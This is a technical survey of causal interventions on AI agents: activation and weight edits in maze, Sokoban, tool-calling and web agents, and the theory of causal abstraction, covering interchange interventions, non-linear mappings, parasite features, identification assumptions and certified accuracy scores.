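The researcher should also hold the seed fixed when comparing an edited episode with the original. Suppose the mouse on the ice chose right but slipped left. With the same slip, choosing left would have taken it right, although a new attempt at going left would succeed 75% of the time. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) applies this reasoning to a whole decision process, using a structural causal model. Given the transition that occurred, the model yields the probability of each transition under a different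 action.

### Three correct moves

Suppose a task needs three correct moves in a row, and the agent makes each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others.

| Edit | Chance of each correct move | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 |
| One step | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.648 |
| Every step | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.512 |

Editing one step lowers the probability of success by 0.081, and editing all three lowers it by 0.217. The combined loss is less than three times 0.081 because an episode with two wrong moves counts as only one failure. The relative difference between the agents grows with the length of the task. With 20 moves, the original agent succeeds 12% of the time and the agent edited at every step about 1%.

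These figures apply when a single wrong move makes the episode fail. If the agent can retry each failed move once, its chance of success at each step rises from 0.9 to 0.99 before the edit, and from 0.8 to 0.96 after it. Success over three moves then falls only from 0.970 to 0.885. The same change to the agent's decisions can thus do much more harm in one environment than in another, and testing single decisions cannot show how much.

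### Deciding differently and meeting different situations

A weight change can raise an agent's error rate by causing it to make worse decisions in the situations it already met, or by leading it into harder ones. Suppose 90% of the original agent's situations are easy and 10% are hard. It errs in 5% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 7.5% overall. Editing a weight raises its error rate in easy situations to 10% and leaves the rate in hard ones at 30%. The additional mistakes also lead to more hard situations, which now make up 40% of those the agent meets.

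To separate the two effects, the researcher saves the situations that each agent met and runs both networks on both sets.

| Error rate | Situations the original agent met | Situations the edited agent met |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 7.5% | 15% |
| Edited network | 12% | 18% |

Using the edited network in the original situations adds 4.5 percentage points, and placing the original network in the situations the edited agent meets adds 7.5. These sum to 12, but the total effect is 10.5. The difference of −1.5 is an interaction, which arises because the edit does harm only in easy situations and the edited agent meets fewer of them. This is Pearl's mediation analysis, with the weights as the cause and the situation as the mediator.

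If the agent has a memory, the saved situation must include the history of observations and actions, and each network has to process that history itself. Copying only the current observation would leave out part of what the agent was responding to.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) divides the effect of a changed action in a related way. In one example, a planner tells another agent which object to pick up. Changing the planner's instruction from the pink object to the green one had the same total effect as changing the other agent's pickup directly. The planner's effect came entirely from the other agent's response, because an instruction does not move anything by itself. The pickup could affect the outcome through the environment and through later actions.

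### Experiments from outside the network

The unrolled graph also lets researchers run causal experiments on an agent whose weights and activations are hidden. In Ortega's method, the researcher records episodes in a simulator, rewinds one to a chosen moment, changes something and lets it continue. The researcher then writes a causal model with a few meaningful variables and estimates its probabilities from many such runs.

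One case concerns where an agent stores information. The agent enters a T-shaped maze and passes a tile that is grass if the reward is at the left end and sand if it is at the right. It can see only one square in each direction, so it must somehow keep this cue until it reaches the junction. One agent had an internal memory and another had none. Without intervention, both went to the correct end at least 97% of the time.

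The agent without a memory could reach the correct end by walking along the wall on the side of the reward, so that its position stored the cue. To test this, the experimenters pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway through the episode. The agent with a memory still reached the correct end 99.6% of the time. The agent without one did so in only 10.7% of episodes when the cue was grass and 0.4% when it was sand. In the unrolled graph, the cue passed through m for the agent with a memory and through w for the agent without one.

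Experiments like this can show which features of the environment an agent responds to, whether it relies on its own memory, and where its behaviour fails to generalise. They work on any architecture but cannot locate the responsible weights. The researcher also has to guess what to change. If the agent had stored the cue in another feature of its surroundings, the push might not have revealed it.

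### Early edits to game-playing networks

Researchers with access to a network's activations can edit them and watch the rest of the episode. Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022) did this in a simulated road junction in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*. When they hid nearby cars from one of two cars, only 86% of trials ended without a collision. They then adjusted that car's activations at every step until a probe's output matched the true state of the road. The median success rate across five trained teams rose above 99% for almost every version of the probe.

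In another of their tasks, a "child" tells a "parent" where it is, and the parent has 20 steps to reach it. Both networks have memories. When the researchers gave the child a false location, the parent never found it. Correcting the child's memory raised success to nearly 80%. Correcting it at more steps generally helped, but with one type of probe the first two steps were enough. An edit can therefore affect behavior long after the researcher makes it if the agents store or communicate the result.

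*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Of the 128 channels in one layer, 11 seemed to track the cheese. Replacing their activations with those from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely move at a key junction in 40% of mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed the move in 11%.

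Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often drew the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured this effect by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along a path. The three-move agent would score 0.9, not 0.729. The average score was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. This measure allows comparison between paths of different lengths, but it doesn't show how errors accumulate. An agent that scores 0.647 on a ten-move path has only about a 1.3% chance of following it without a detour. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

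Sokoban is a harder test because a mistake can be permanent. The player has to get four boxes onto four targets and can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner may be stuck for good. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports signals in one network that predicted where it would push boxes up to 50 steps later. Editing these signals could change what the agent did. But once the researchers stopped enforcing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. The effect of an edit at one step can therefore fade even in a network with a memory, because the network keeps recomputing what to do.

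### Editing a plan in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on such plans. The experiment used the same network design, with three layers that each run three times per move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers in memory for every square of the 8 × 8 board. The network is "model-free", meaning its designers did not give it a separate model for predicting the results of its moves.

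Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts at each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it will not;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Both concepts describe the future, so the researchers could label a square only after the episode had ended. They trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes. A probe given only a square's own 32 numbers predicted both concepts far better than one given the raw board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

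The network appeared to build these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate as the network kept computing, which suggests that it was refining a plan.

To test whether the plan controls behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. In one set of levels the agent could take either route, and in the other it could push a box along either. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. Training each probe had produced a vector for every answer, such as "never" or "down". The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route at every step. They also added the vector for a direction that led into the long route, but only until the agent or the box had made that move.

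An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The controls used vectors of similar size from untrained probes. Each figure below averages five sets of probes, tested on 200 levels of each type.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probes | Agent's route: random probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
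| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the signals guide behaviour over an entire episode, but the controls are less reassuring than their averages suggest. For the agent's route, the random vectors' success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some of them must have worked quite often. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can push the agent onto the other route. The result for boxes in the third layer is the most convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there.

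The levels also made success easier, since both routes led to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues instead changed individual moves on difficult levels. Editing the predicted direction of a box had the intended effect 49.3% of the time, and editing the agent's own direction only 7.1%. The figure for boxes rose to 82.5% when they required only that at least one of the three alternative directions work without obviously trapping the box. The network seems to resist some edits that would ruin the level, though the researchers suggest that edits failed because they changed only one square, while the signals at other squares still encoded the old plan.

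Bush and colleagues also examined how planning emerged in training. They saved a checkpoint after every million steps of experience, up to 50 million. At each checkpoint, they measured how well probes could read the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when it had to wait five steps before moving. The two measures rose together. The agent began to benefit reliably from the extra time only once probes could read the plan fairly well.

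That comparison is observational, and general improvement could raise both measures. The edits show that the finished network uses its plan. To show that waiting became useful because the network learned to form the plan, researchers would have to alter the plan signals at several checkpoints and test whether the benefit of waiting disappears.

### Whether to call a tool

Language-model agents act by writing text, and they often decide whether to call a tool, such as a web search, or answer directly. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found that changing one verb in a request could reverse this decision. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in ordinary text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept 500 pairs of prompts in which changing the verb had this effect.

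Patching located the decision in layer 24, at the last position of the prompt. The average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt at that point gave a vector. Adding this vector made the model call a tool on every held-out "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "write" prompts. Further tests suggested that the instructions and tool descriptions in the prompt create a strong tendency to call tools, which verbs such as "discuss" suppress.

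The vector had less effect in realistic conversations. The researchers tested it on a customer-service benchmark with 16 to 43 tools and thousands of words of earlier interaction. At 200 points where the model had been about to call a tool, subtracting the vector prevented 36.7% of the calls. At 200 points where it had been about to reply in text, adding the vector produced a call 70.0% of the time. A random vector of the same size changed 1.5% and 0% of these decisions, respectively.

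These controls make a causal effect hard to doubt. But each test altered one decision and recorded only whether a tool call began, not whether the agent chose the right tool or solved the customer's problem. The effect on the rest of the conversation is therefore unknown.

### Signals that are readable but hard to use

A signal that a probe can read easily may give a researcher little control. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Before the model reasoned, probes identified with 100% accuracy whether it held the key and whether the door was open. Yet the model often chose poor moves. In three cases it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

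The "belief-action gap" in the title is the value an agent loses by not taking the best action for the state it seems to believe it is in. Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate those beliefs and inferred the value of each state from the model's own choices. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the probes became less accurate at decoding the agent's position. The better decisions therefore did not come from a clearer internal record of position, at least not one these probes could detect.

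The researchers then tried to redirect the model's action by editing activations at the last 12 tokens of its reasoning. Adding a direction associated with the desired action succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing a small part of the activations with those from another decision never worked. Replacing the whole state over the 12 tokens redirected 20.8% of actions at the best layer.

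Editing the written reasoning was much more effective. The researchers added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. This changed the preferred action in every case where the action the model eventually took had a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases.

This contrast involves two different signals. At those 12 tokens, probes could read well how decisive the model was, while the edits tried to change which action it chose. The edits may also have come too late. The model's preference typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, and replacing the last few tokens leaves all the earlier text for the model to read. Okcu and colleagues conclude only that these particular edits failed, not that the model ignores the information.

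### How much history matters

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied an agent that must archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. Sometimes the agent gets a message that a file's lock has switched, without being told the new state. The agent can always work out the current state from the history in its prompt.

Across 500 episodes per condition, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it acted without reasoning. When it reasoned before each action, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%, whether or not its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. Keeping the earlier reasoning helped more in 16-turn episodes, where it lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

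Agents that behave differently end up in different situations. To isolate the effect of the decision itself, Mouseli and Moayedi also gave the model identical saved histories and varied only the reasoning before the next command. The model broke the rule in 49% of attempts without reasoning and in 6% with its own reasoning. With meaningless filler of the same length, the rate was 47%. With an accurate table of every file's state, it was still 32%, so accurate state information was evidently not enough for a safe action.

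Retained notes could also do harm. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had a note that correctly described a file as unlocked, then received a message that the file's lock had switched. Without new reasoning, the model moved the newly locked file in 31 cases when its notes were in the prompt and in 10 when they were not. With both notes and new reasoning, it moved the file in 21.

To test whether the action depends on the history or the reasoning, the researchers wrote pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked, then swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given the original reasoning, but it moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed altered the decision in at most two pairs.

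When the model acted without reasoning, the history mattered more. Patching activations at positions in the history reproduced up to 57% of the lock's effect on the log probability of moving the file. When the researchers asked the model whether the file was locked, its answer depended mostly on activations at the words of the question. A model's answer about the state of the world can therefore come from different signals than its action, which makes the answer a poor guide to why it acted.

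### Invented buttons on web pages

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) investigates a fault in a web-browsing agent. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was given a list of the possible actions on a page, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it chose were not on the list, such as typing into a search box that did not exist.

A probe could partly predict the error before the model had written anything, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering along a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. Over ten independent steps, the chance of avoiding the error at every step would rise from 2% to 36%. However, a valid action can still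 be useless, and the steered agent would visit different pages, where these rates might not hold.

The steering also lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the format of the action list, so the direction partly reflects how the prompt presents the options. Attempts to find the responsible components did worse than steering. The best combination of attention heads and MLP layers corrected 8.9% of the errors and made 2.4% of the valid actions invalid.

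Patching was also difficult because it needs closely matched inputs, and the valid and invented actions came from different pages, tasks and histories. The researchers tried to create matched pairs by deleting the model's chosen action from the list. This produced an invented action in only 38% of cases, and after a single step the two runs had diverged too far to compare. Patching can still test one decision from a saved prompt, as in the file-system study, but it cannot by itself explain a failure that built up over several pages.

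### Weight edits scored on whole episodes

All the internal edits in these studies changed activations or text. A single search in December 2026 found two experiments that deliberately edited an agent's weights and then scored whole episodes, both from November 2026. The Space Invaders study, which cut connections and scored complete games, is an older example, and there may be others.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude the weights of small networks that failed at simple control tasks, along with the code of each task and a recording of one failed episode. Claude had to propose new weights in a single reply. One network had to drive a weak car up a hill and never succeeded in 1,024 episodes. All five of Claude's edits raised its success rate to at least 99.9%, and the best changed 1.5% of the weights. Another network had to land a spacecraft but hovered without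 landing. The best edit changed 19.2% of its weights and raised its average score from −119 to 249.5.

The episodes used fixed random seeds and only the weights changed, so the edits clearly caused the improvement. This doesn't show that the original values of those weights had caused the failure. In at least one attempt on the lander, Claude rebuilt the network to follow a known hand-written landing rule, which replaced the faulty decision process without identifying what was wrong with it.

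*Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) edited a much larger policy, which controlled a robot. Under one wording of its instructions, the robot let go of objects too early, and a more explicit wording largely prevented this. The edit used a formula to change MLP weights in 17 layers so that the original wording would produce internal signals more like those produced by the explicit wording. The full version of the edit changed about 450 million stored values, or 13.4% of the policy's total.

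The paper presents such edits as a fix for the misreading, but its appendix also describes attempts that failed. In one test, an edited policy succeeded in 9 of 64 episodes. The unedited policy succeeded in 13 and 9 on two runs with the same seeds, and in 57 when given the explicit wording. The two same-seed runs differed by four successes although nothing had changed, so a small gain after a weight edit could easily be chance.

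Fine-tuning also changes weights, though without selecting them individually. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) compares it with activation edits for a team of robots that could already navigate and had to learn to hold a formation. A second network chose small edits to the robots' activations at every step, while the original weights stayed frozen. The formation score rose to about 3.2 times its original level, and the robots kept most of their ability to navigate. The paper reports less forgetting than with training the policy's weights directly, a difference that the formation score alone would not have shown.

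## Testing a causal explanation of an agent's decisions

An edit can fix an agent's behaviour without showing how the agent had been making its decisions, as when Claude rebuilt the spacecraft controller around a known landing rule. An explanation has to describe those decisions as a few meaningful steps between what the agent observes and what it does. Intervening on these steps should have the same effects as making the corresponding interventions in the network. Causal abstraction is the theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one in this sense.

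### Mapping a network onto a simple model

In the theory of Geiger and colleagues, a mapping between a network and a simple model consists of:

- a division of the network's units into separate groups, one for each variable of the simple model, with any remaining units left out;
- a rule for each group that translates its activations into a value of the matching variable.

Let τ translate a complete state of the network into a state of the simple model, and let ω translate an intervention on the network into the matching intervention on the simple model. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that has a match,

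τ(state of the network under i) = state of the simple model under ω(i).

In other words, it makes no difference whether a researcher intervenes on the network and translates the result, or translates the intervention and applies it to the simple model.

Any such mapping amounts to dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging some of their values. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁) and x₁ + x₂, and the output is half their sum. For the inputs 5 and 4, the units are 1, 0 and 9, so the output is 5. If we drop the third unit, merge the other two and record only which of them is positive, we get a simple model that determines which number is larger and outputs it.

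By Geiger and colleagues' own equation, the simple model is not an abstraction of the network, though they present it as one. The simple model is right for every input, so ordinary inputs cannot reveal the mistake. But if the inputs stay at 5 and 4 while the merged pair of units is set to 0 and 1, the values it has for the inputs 1 and 2, the simple model's decision becomes "the second number is larger", and the output should be 4. The network outputs (0 + 1 + 9)/2 = 5, because those two units carry the size of the difference as well as its direction.

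### Interchange interventions and the addition example

In an interchange intervention, the researcher patches activations from a "source" input into a run on a "base" input, makes the matching swap in the simple model, and compares the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the outputs agree. If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the score is ordinary accuracy.

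The Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, using hidden units L1, L2 and L3. The proposed explanation is

S = a + b, w = c, total = S + w.

Suppose a researcher suspects that L3 holds S. The test has four steps.

1. Run the simple model on [1, 3, 5]. S is 4 and the total is 9.
2. Run it on [4, 5, 6]. S is 9 and the total is 15.
3. Return to [1, 3, 5] and replace the 4 with the 9. The total is now 9 + 5 = 14.
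4. Make the same swap in the network, replacing L3's activation for [1, 3, 5] with its activation for [4, 5, 6].

An output of 14 is evidence that L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers. The network would still output 9 if L3 had no effect, and would output 15 if L3 held the total. A single match could be a coincidence, so the researcher repeats the test with many pairs of inputs.

Researchers can try every swap in a very small network, but only a sample of them in a language model. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it takes two pairs of shapes and outputs whether both pairs match or neither does. The explanation is that the network checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, or 531,441 when each of the two checks takes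 its value from its own source. The network's output matched the explanation's prediction every time.

Trained networks also rarely keep a variable in a single unit. If two units store the numbers a and b rotated by 20 degrees, each unit contains a mixture of both, and swapping one unit disturbs both. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of a layer's activations so that some of the rotated coordinates can represent a variable. The researcher swaps those coordinates, reverses the rotation and runs the rest of the network.

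### Changes to rules as well as values

The interventions so far have replaced values. The 2025 version of Geiger and colleagues' theory also allows i to be an edit that turns a variable's old equation into a new one. Such edits include every possible change from one causal model to another with the same variables, and so any change to the weights of a network with a fixed architecture, although the extension was meant to handle variables spread over several units.

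Suppose L3 computes a + b, and a researcher doubles the weight on a. The researcher then makes the same change in the simple model, replacing S = a + b with S = 2a + b. Both models should now output 10 for [1, 3, 5]. If the researcher then replaces S with its value for [4, 5, 6], which is 2 × 4 + 5 = 13, both should output 13 + 5 = 18. If the models agree across many such tests, the simple model describes both the original decision rule and the altered one.

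The theory requires the edits it translates to behave like hard interventions in two ways. Edits to different variables must give the same result in any order, and a later edit to a variable must cancel an earlier one. "Double the weight" breaks the second requirement, but "replace the equation with 2a + b" meets both, so a researcher can usually restate a weight change in an acceptable form. Finding the matching change in the simple model is harder. Fine-tuning may alter millions of weights slightly, and the result may not correspond to a simple new equation for S.

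### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Suppose L3 is a group of units instead of a single unit. The swap gives 14 whether the group holds the sum 9 or holds the 4 and the 5 separately for a later layer to add. The two explanations describe different computations but get the same score.

Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that the score depends only on the simple model's output after each swap, not on the steps that produced it. They used this fact to train a mapping without writing any algorithm. The researcher lists the possible answers and states which one a swap should produce, and the method reads the targets from the network's own probabilities. On a standard benchmark, it performed about as well as a method trained with a full algorithm, given the same amount of data and training. A variant also made the network give the researchers'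 chosen answers in 94.8% of held-out cases. The results are useful for controlling a network, but they also show that a high score gives little information about the steps of an algorithm.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one mapping may work between a given network and a given simple model. Kadu and colleagues showed that testing one place at a time leaves further gaps.

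Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In the task with pairs of shapes, one explanation is that the network checks both pairs and then compares the answers. Another is that it checks the left pair and does everything else in a single step. The second only leaves out a variable that the first includes, so both can be true.

When explanations conflict, a different experiment may separate them. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. In the addition network, the researcher could look for a part of L3 that carries only the first number. Swapping that part alone would give 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 if L3 stores the numbers separately. If L3 holds only their sum, no such part exists, and [4, 5, 6] and [2, 7, 6] should produce identical activations there. Until someone runs a test like this, the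 researcher can conclude only that several explanations fit.

### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

A rotation is a restricted kind of mapping. The theory also permits curved, non-linear mappings, which can find variables that a network stores in a more complicated way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the mapping's complexity, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof makes these assumptions:

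- the possible inputs can be counted, as texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- some activation in each layer leads to every possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network gives the right answers.

Because each input produces a different activation, a sufficiently complex mapping can work like a lookup table, matching each swap to an activation that happens to produce the required answer. This can happen even if the network computes nothing resembling the algorithm's variables.

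The experiments went further than the theorem by showing that the mappings also fitted networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints, on naming the indirect object. In the simple model, one variable records which of the two names is the giver's, and the output is the other name. With non-linear mappings, interchange accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights. The explanation for the pairs of shapes scored over 80% in a small network with random weights.

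One reply is to test the mapping on new material. The mapping generalised to new sentences with familiar names, but its accuracy was low on names that were not in the data used to fit it. A random split into training and test sentences would not have exposed this problem, so holding out names, objects or situations is a better test.

The other reply is to allow only linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can do so. Muratore and Mathis also use only linear mappings because of Sutter and colleagues' objection. This restriction is sensible, but it makes the evidence for the explanation depend partly on the assumption that networks store information linearly. If a network stores some variable non-linearly, a linear search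 may miss it. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for balancing a mapping's simplicity against its accuracy.

### Activations the network would not normally produce

Even a simple swap of activation values between inputs can put a network into a state that no input would cause. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* for a layer with two units whose natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the disc's centre, one natural activation is (r, 0), at the right edge, and another is (0, r), at the top edge. Combining the first coordinate of the first with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Enough swaps will produce an activation outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the units' axes.

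The problem also appeared in real networks with three common methods: adding an average difference between two sets of activations, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and using a version of distributed alignment search. In each case, the edited activations differed more from natural activations than natural samples differed from each other.

Whether an unusual activation matters depends on the claim being tested. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output does not change. But an unusual activation can switch on a pathway that is inactive for normal inputs. If that pathway produces the expected answer, the experiment seems to confirm a false explanation. An edit can also change behaviour in situations that the experiment does not cover, which would be easy to miss in an agent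 tested on one decision at a time.

When training the mapping, Grant and colleagues add a penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the difference between the two without lowering accuracy on the swaps. A version that applies only to the coordinates that matter for the variable improved results on unfamiliar inputs in artificial tasks. Grant and colleagues call this an initial step. The penalty would not detect an activation that looks natural but is wrong for the input.

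### Edits that work by a route the network does not use

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen even with linear mappings. A language model that chooses between "is" and "are" might have one unit, g, that records whether the subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (1), but that nothing later in the network uses. Another unit, n, controls the verb, which is plural when n is positive. A researcher could then test the absurd explanation that feminine subjects take plural verbs.

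A linear mapping can describe the two units, without losing information, with the coordinates p = g and q = n − g. The experimenter swaps p and leaves q alone. For "man", g and n are both −1, so q = 0. Copying p = 1 from "woman" while q stays at 0 changes n to 1, and the model writes "are".

| Activation | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man", unedited | −1 | −1 | is |
| "The woman", unedited | 1 | −1 | is |
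| "The man", with p copied from "the woman" | 1 | 1 | are |
| "The women", unedited | 1 | 1 | are |

The swap succeeds because the mapping ties gender to number, although the two are unconnected in the network. The edited activation is also identical to the natural one for "the women", so a check for unusual activations would not detect the problem.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear mapping of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly, another controls the output, and the gaps between the groups are large enough. Under stricter conditions, a plain rotation is enough. They found such a mapping for the gender example in a real model, Pythia-1b.

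Another case from Sutter and colleagues is more worrying because a researcher might believe it. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a published benchmark suggests that it may use a variable for carrying the one. Since 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the swaps worked well when Sutter and colleagues allowed the rotation to be followed by any linear change to just two coordinates.

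Three checks suggest that the model does not add this way. Removing the two coordinates left accuracy at 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after removing two random ones. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. The same carry signal could also be tied to changes in the answer by amounts other than 10, which have nothing to do with carrying. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the activations already lay in the region that produced the right verb.

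The removal test is the weakest of the three because other components can compensate for the removed one. The right-angle test is more informative, but it requires a mapping that researchers can plot in two dimensions.

Sutter and colleagues also recount an earlier dispute over a similar illusion. Makelov and colleagues had described edits that link a direction with no effect on the output to a dormant one, which affects the output but does not normally vary. Wu and colleagues replied that an edit isn't false just because it uses a direction that later layers ignore, since a genuine variable may lie partly along such directions. That reply is fair, but it does not resolve the problem with the gender example, which is that it joins two unrelated signals. Whether two signals are unrelated is a judgement, and Sutter and colleagues define "unrelated" only informally.

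### Matching claims to evidence

All these objections concern experiments in which the edit changed the output as predicted but the researchers drew the wrong conclusion from it. In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues argued that such conclusions often belong to a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy than the evidence for them. Using refusal as an example, they set out what evidence at each level can support.

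| Level | Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Activations in a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded from that layer | That layer computes refusal |
| Doing | Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or it will work against new tricks |
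| Imagining | On a prompt that tricked the model into complying, changed activations produce a refusal | The change would have caused refusal on that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

They find the same mismatch between evidence and claims in common methods. A sparse autoencoder finds directions that can reconstruct each activation using only a few at a time. This is observational evidence, but researchers often treat the directions as the model's own unique set of concepts. Circuit studies show that removing some components changes behaviour on the prompts tested. This is interventional evidence, but it does not establish that the circuit is the only place where the behaviour could be located.

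In a tool-calling experiment on Qwen3-8B, an edit stopped every tool call on short test prompts but was much less effective in realistic conversations. The results on short prompts alone would not have justified claiming to have found the model's switch for calling tools.

Joshi and colleagues want each paper to state the exact quantity it estimates, the interventions it covers and the alternative explanations it cannot rule out. Some ambiguities come from the data. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the examples studied, no method can separate their effects without further assumptions.

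*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) makes a related demand. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to single out the claimed cause. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three: the chosen components account for all the relevant pathways, the patch does not activate a dormant one, and the output measure reflects the behaviour in question. They ask authors who make a causal claim to do the following:

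- state in the abstract whether the claim is causal;
- name the strategy that is meant to identify the cause;
- list the assumptions;
- test at least one of them;
- explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails.

The carry experiment shows how this would help. The claim would be that Llama uses two particular coordinates to carry the one, and one assumption would be that ordinary addition uses them too. Removing the coordinates tests that assumption, and the result counts against it. This leaves only the smaller claim that editing the coordinates can change the tens digit.

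Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, though six partly discussed them. Five papers treated a good score on some measure as causal support without further argument, and three partly did so. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts do not show how common the problem is.

In a second audit, two coders assessed how far assumptions were disclosed in 30 papers, and they agreed on only 57% of the papers. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 had a section dedicated to disclosing assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not know what the main texts contained. The argument for disclosure does not depend on these numbers, though disclosure alone would not have made any of the faulty edits valid.

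### Certifying an accuracy score

Suppose a simple model agrees with a network on 960 of 1,000 swaps. The 96% score is an estimate from a sample, and it may be too high by chance, especially if the researcher kept checking the results and stopped when they looked good. In July 2026, Asiaee proposed certified interventional fidelity, a way to attach a guarantee to such scores.

The researcher first declares two distributions, one for the inputs and one for the interventions. The target is the average score over both. With n independent tests, a number fixed in advance, and a score between 0 and 1, the estimate is within

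√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the researcher can certify an accuracy of at least 91.7%. A margin of one point would take about 18,400 tests.

This guarantee fails if the researcher uses interim results to decide when to stop. Asiaee also uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that hold for every sample size at once, to handle this case. The simplest version replaces δ after n tests with 6δ/(π²n²). These smaller allowances add up to δ over all values of n, so the total risk of error stays at 5% however often the researcher looks. The margin is therefore wider, at 9.5 points after 1,000 tests, which lowers the certified accuracy to 86.5%. A more elaborate version accounts for how much the scores vary, and it needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

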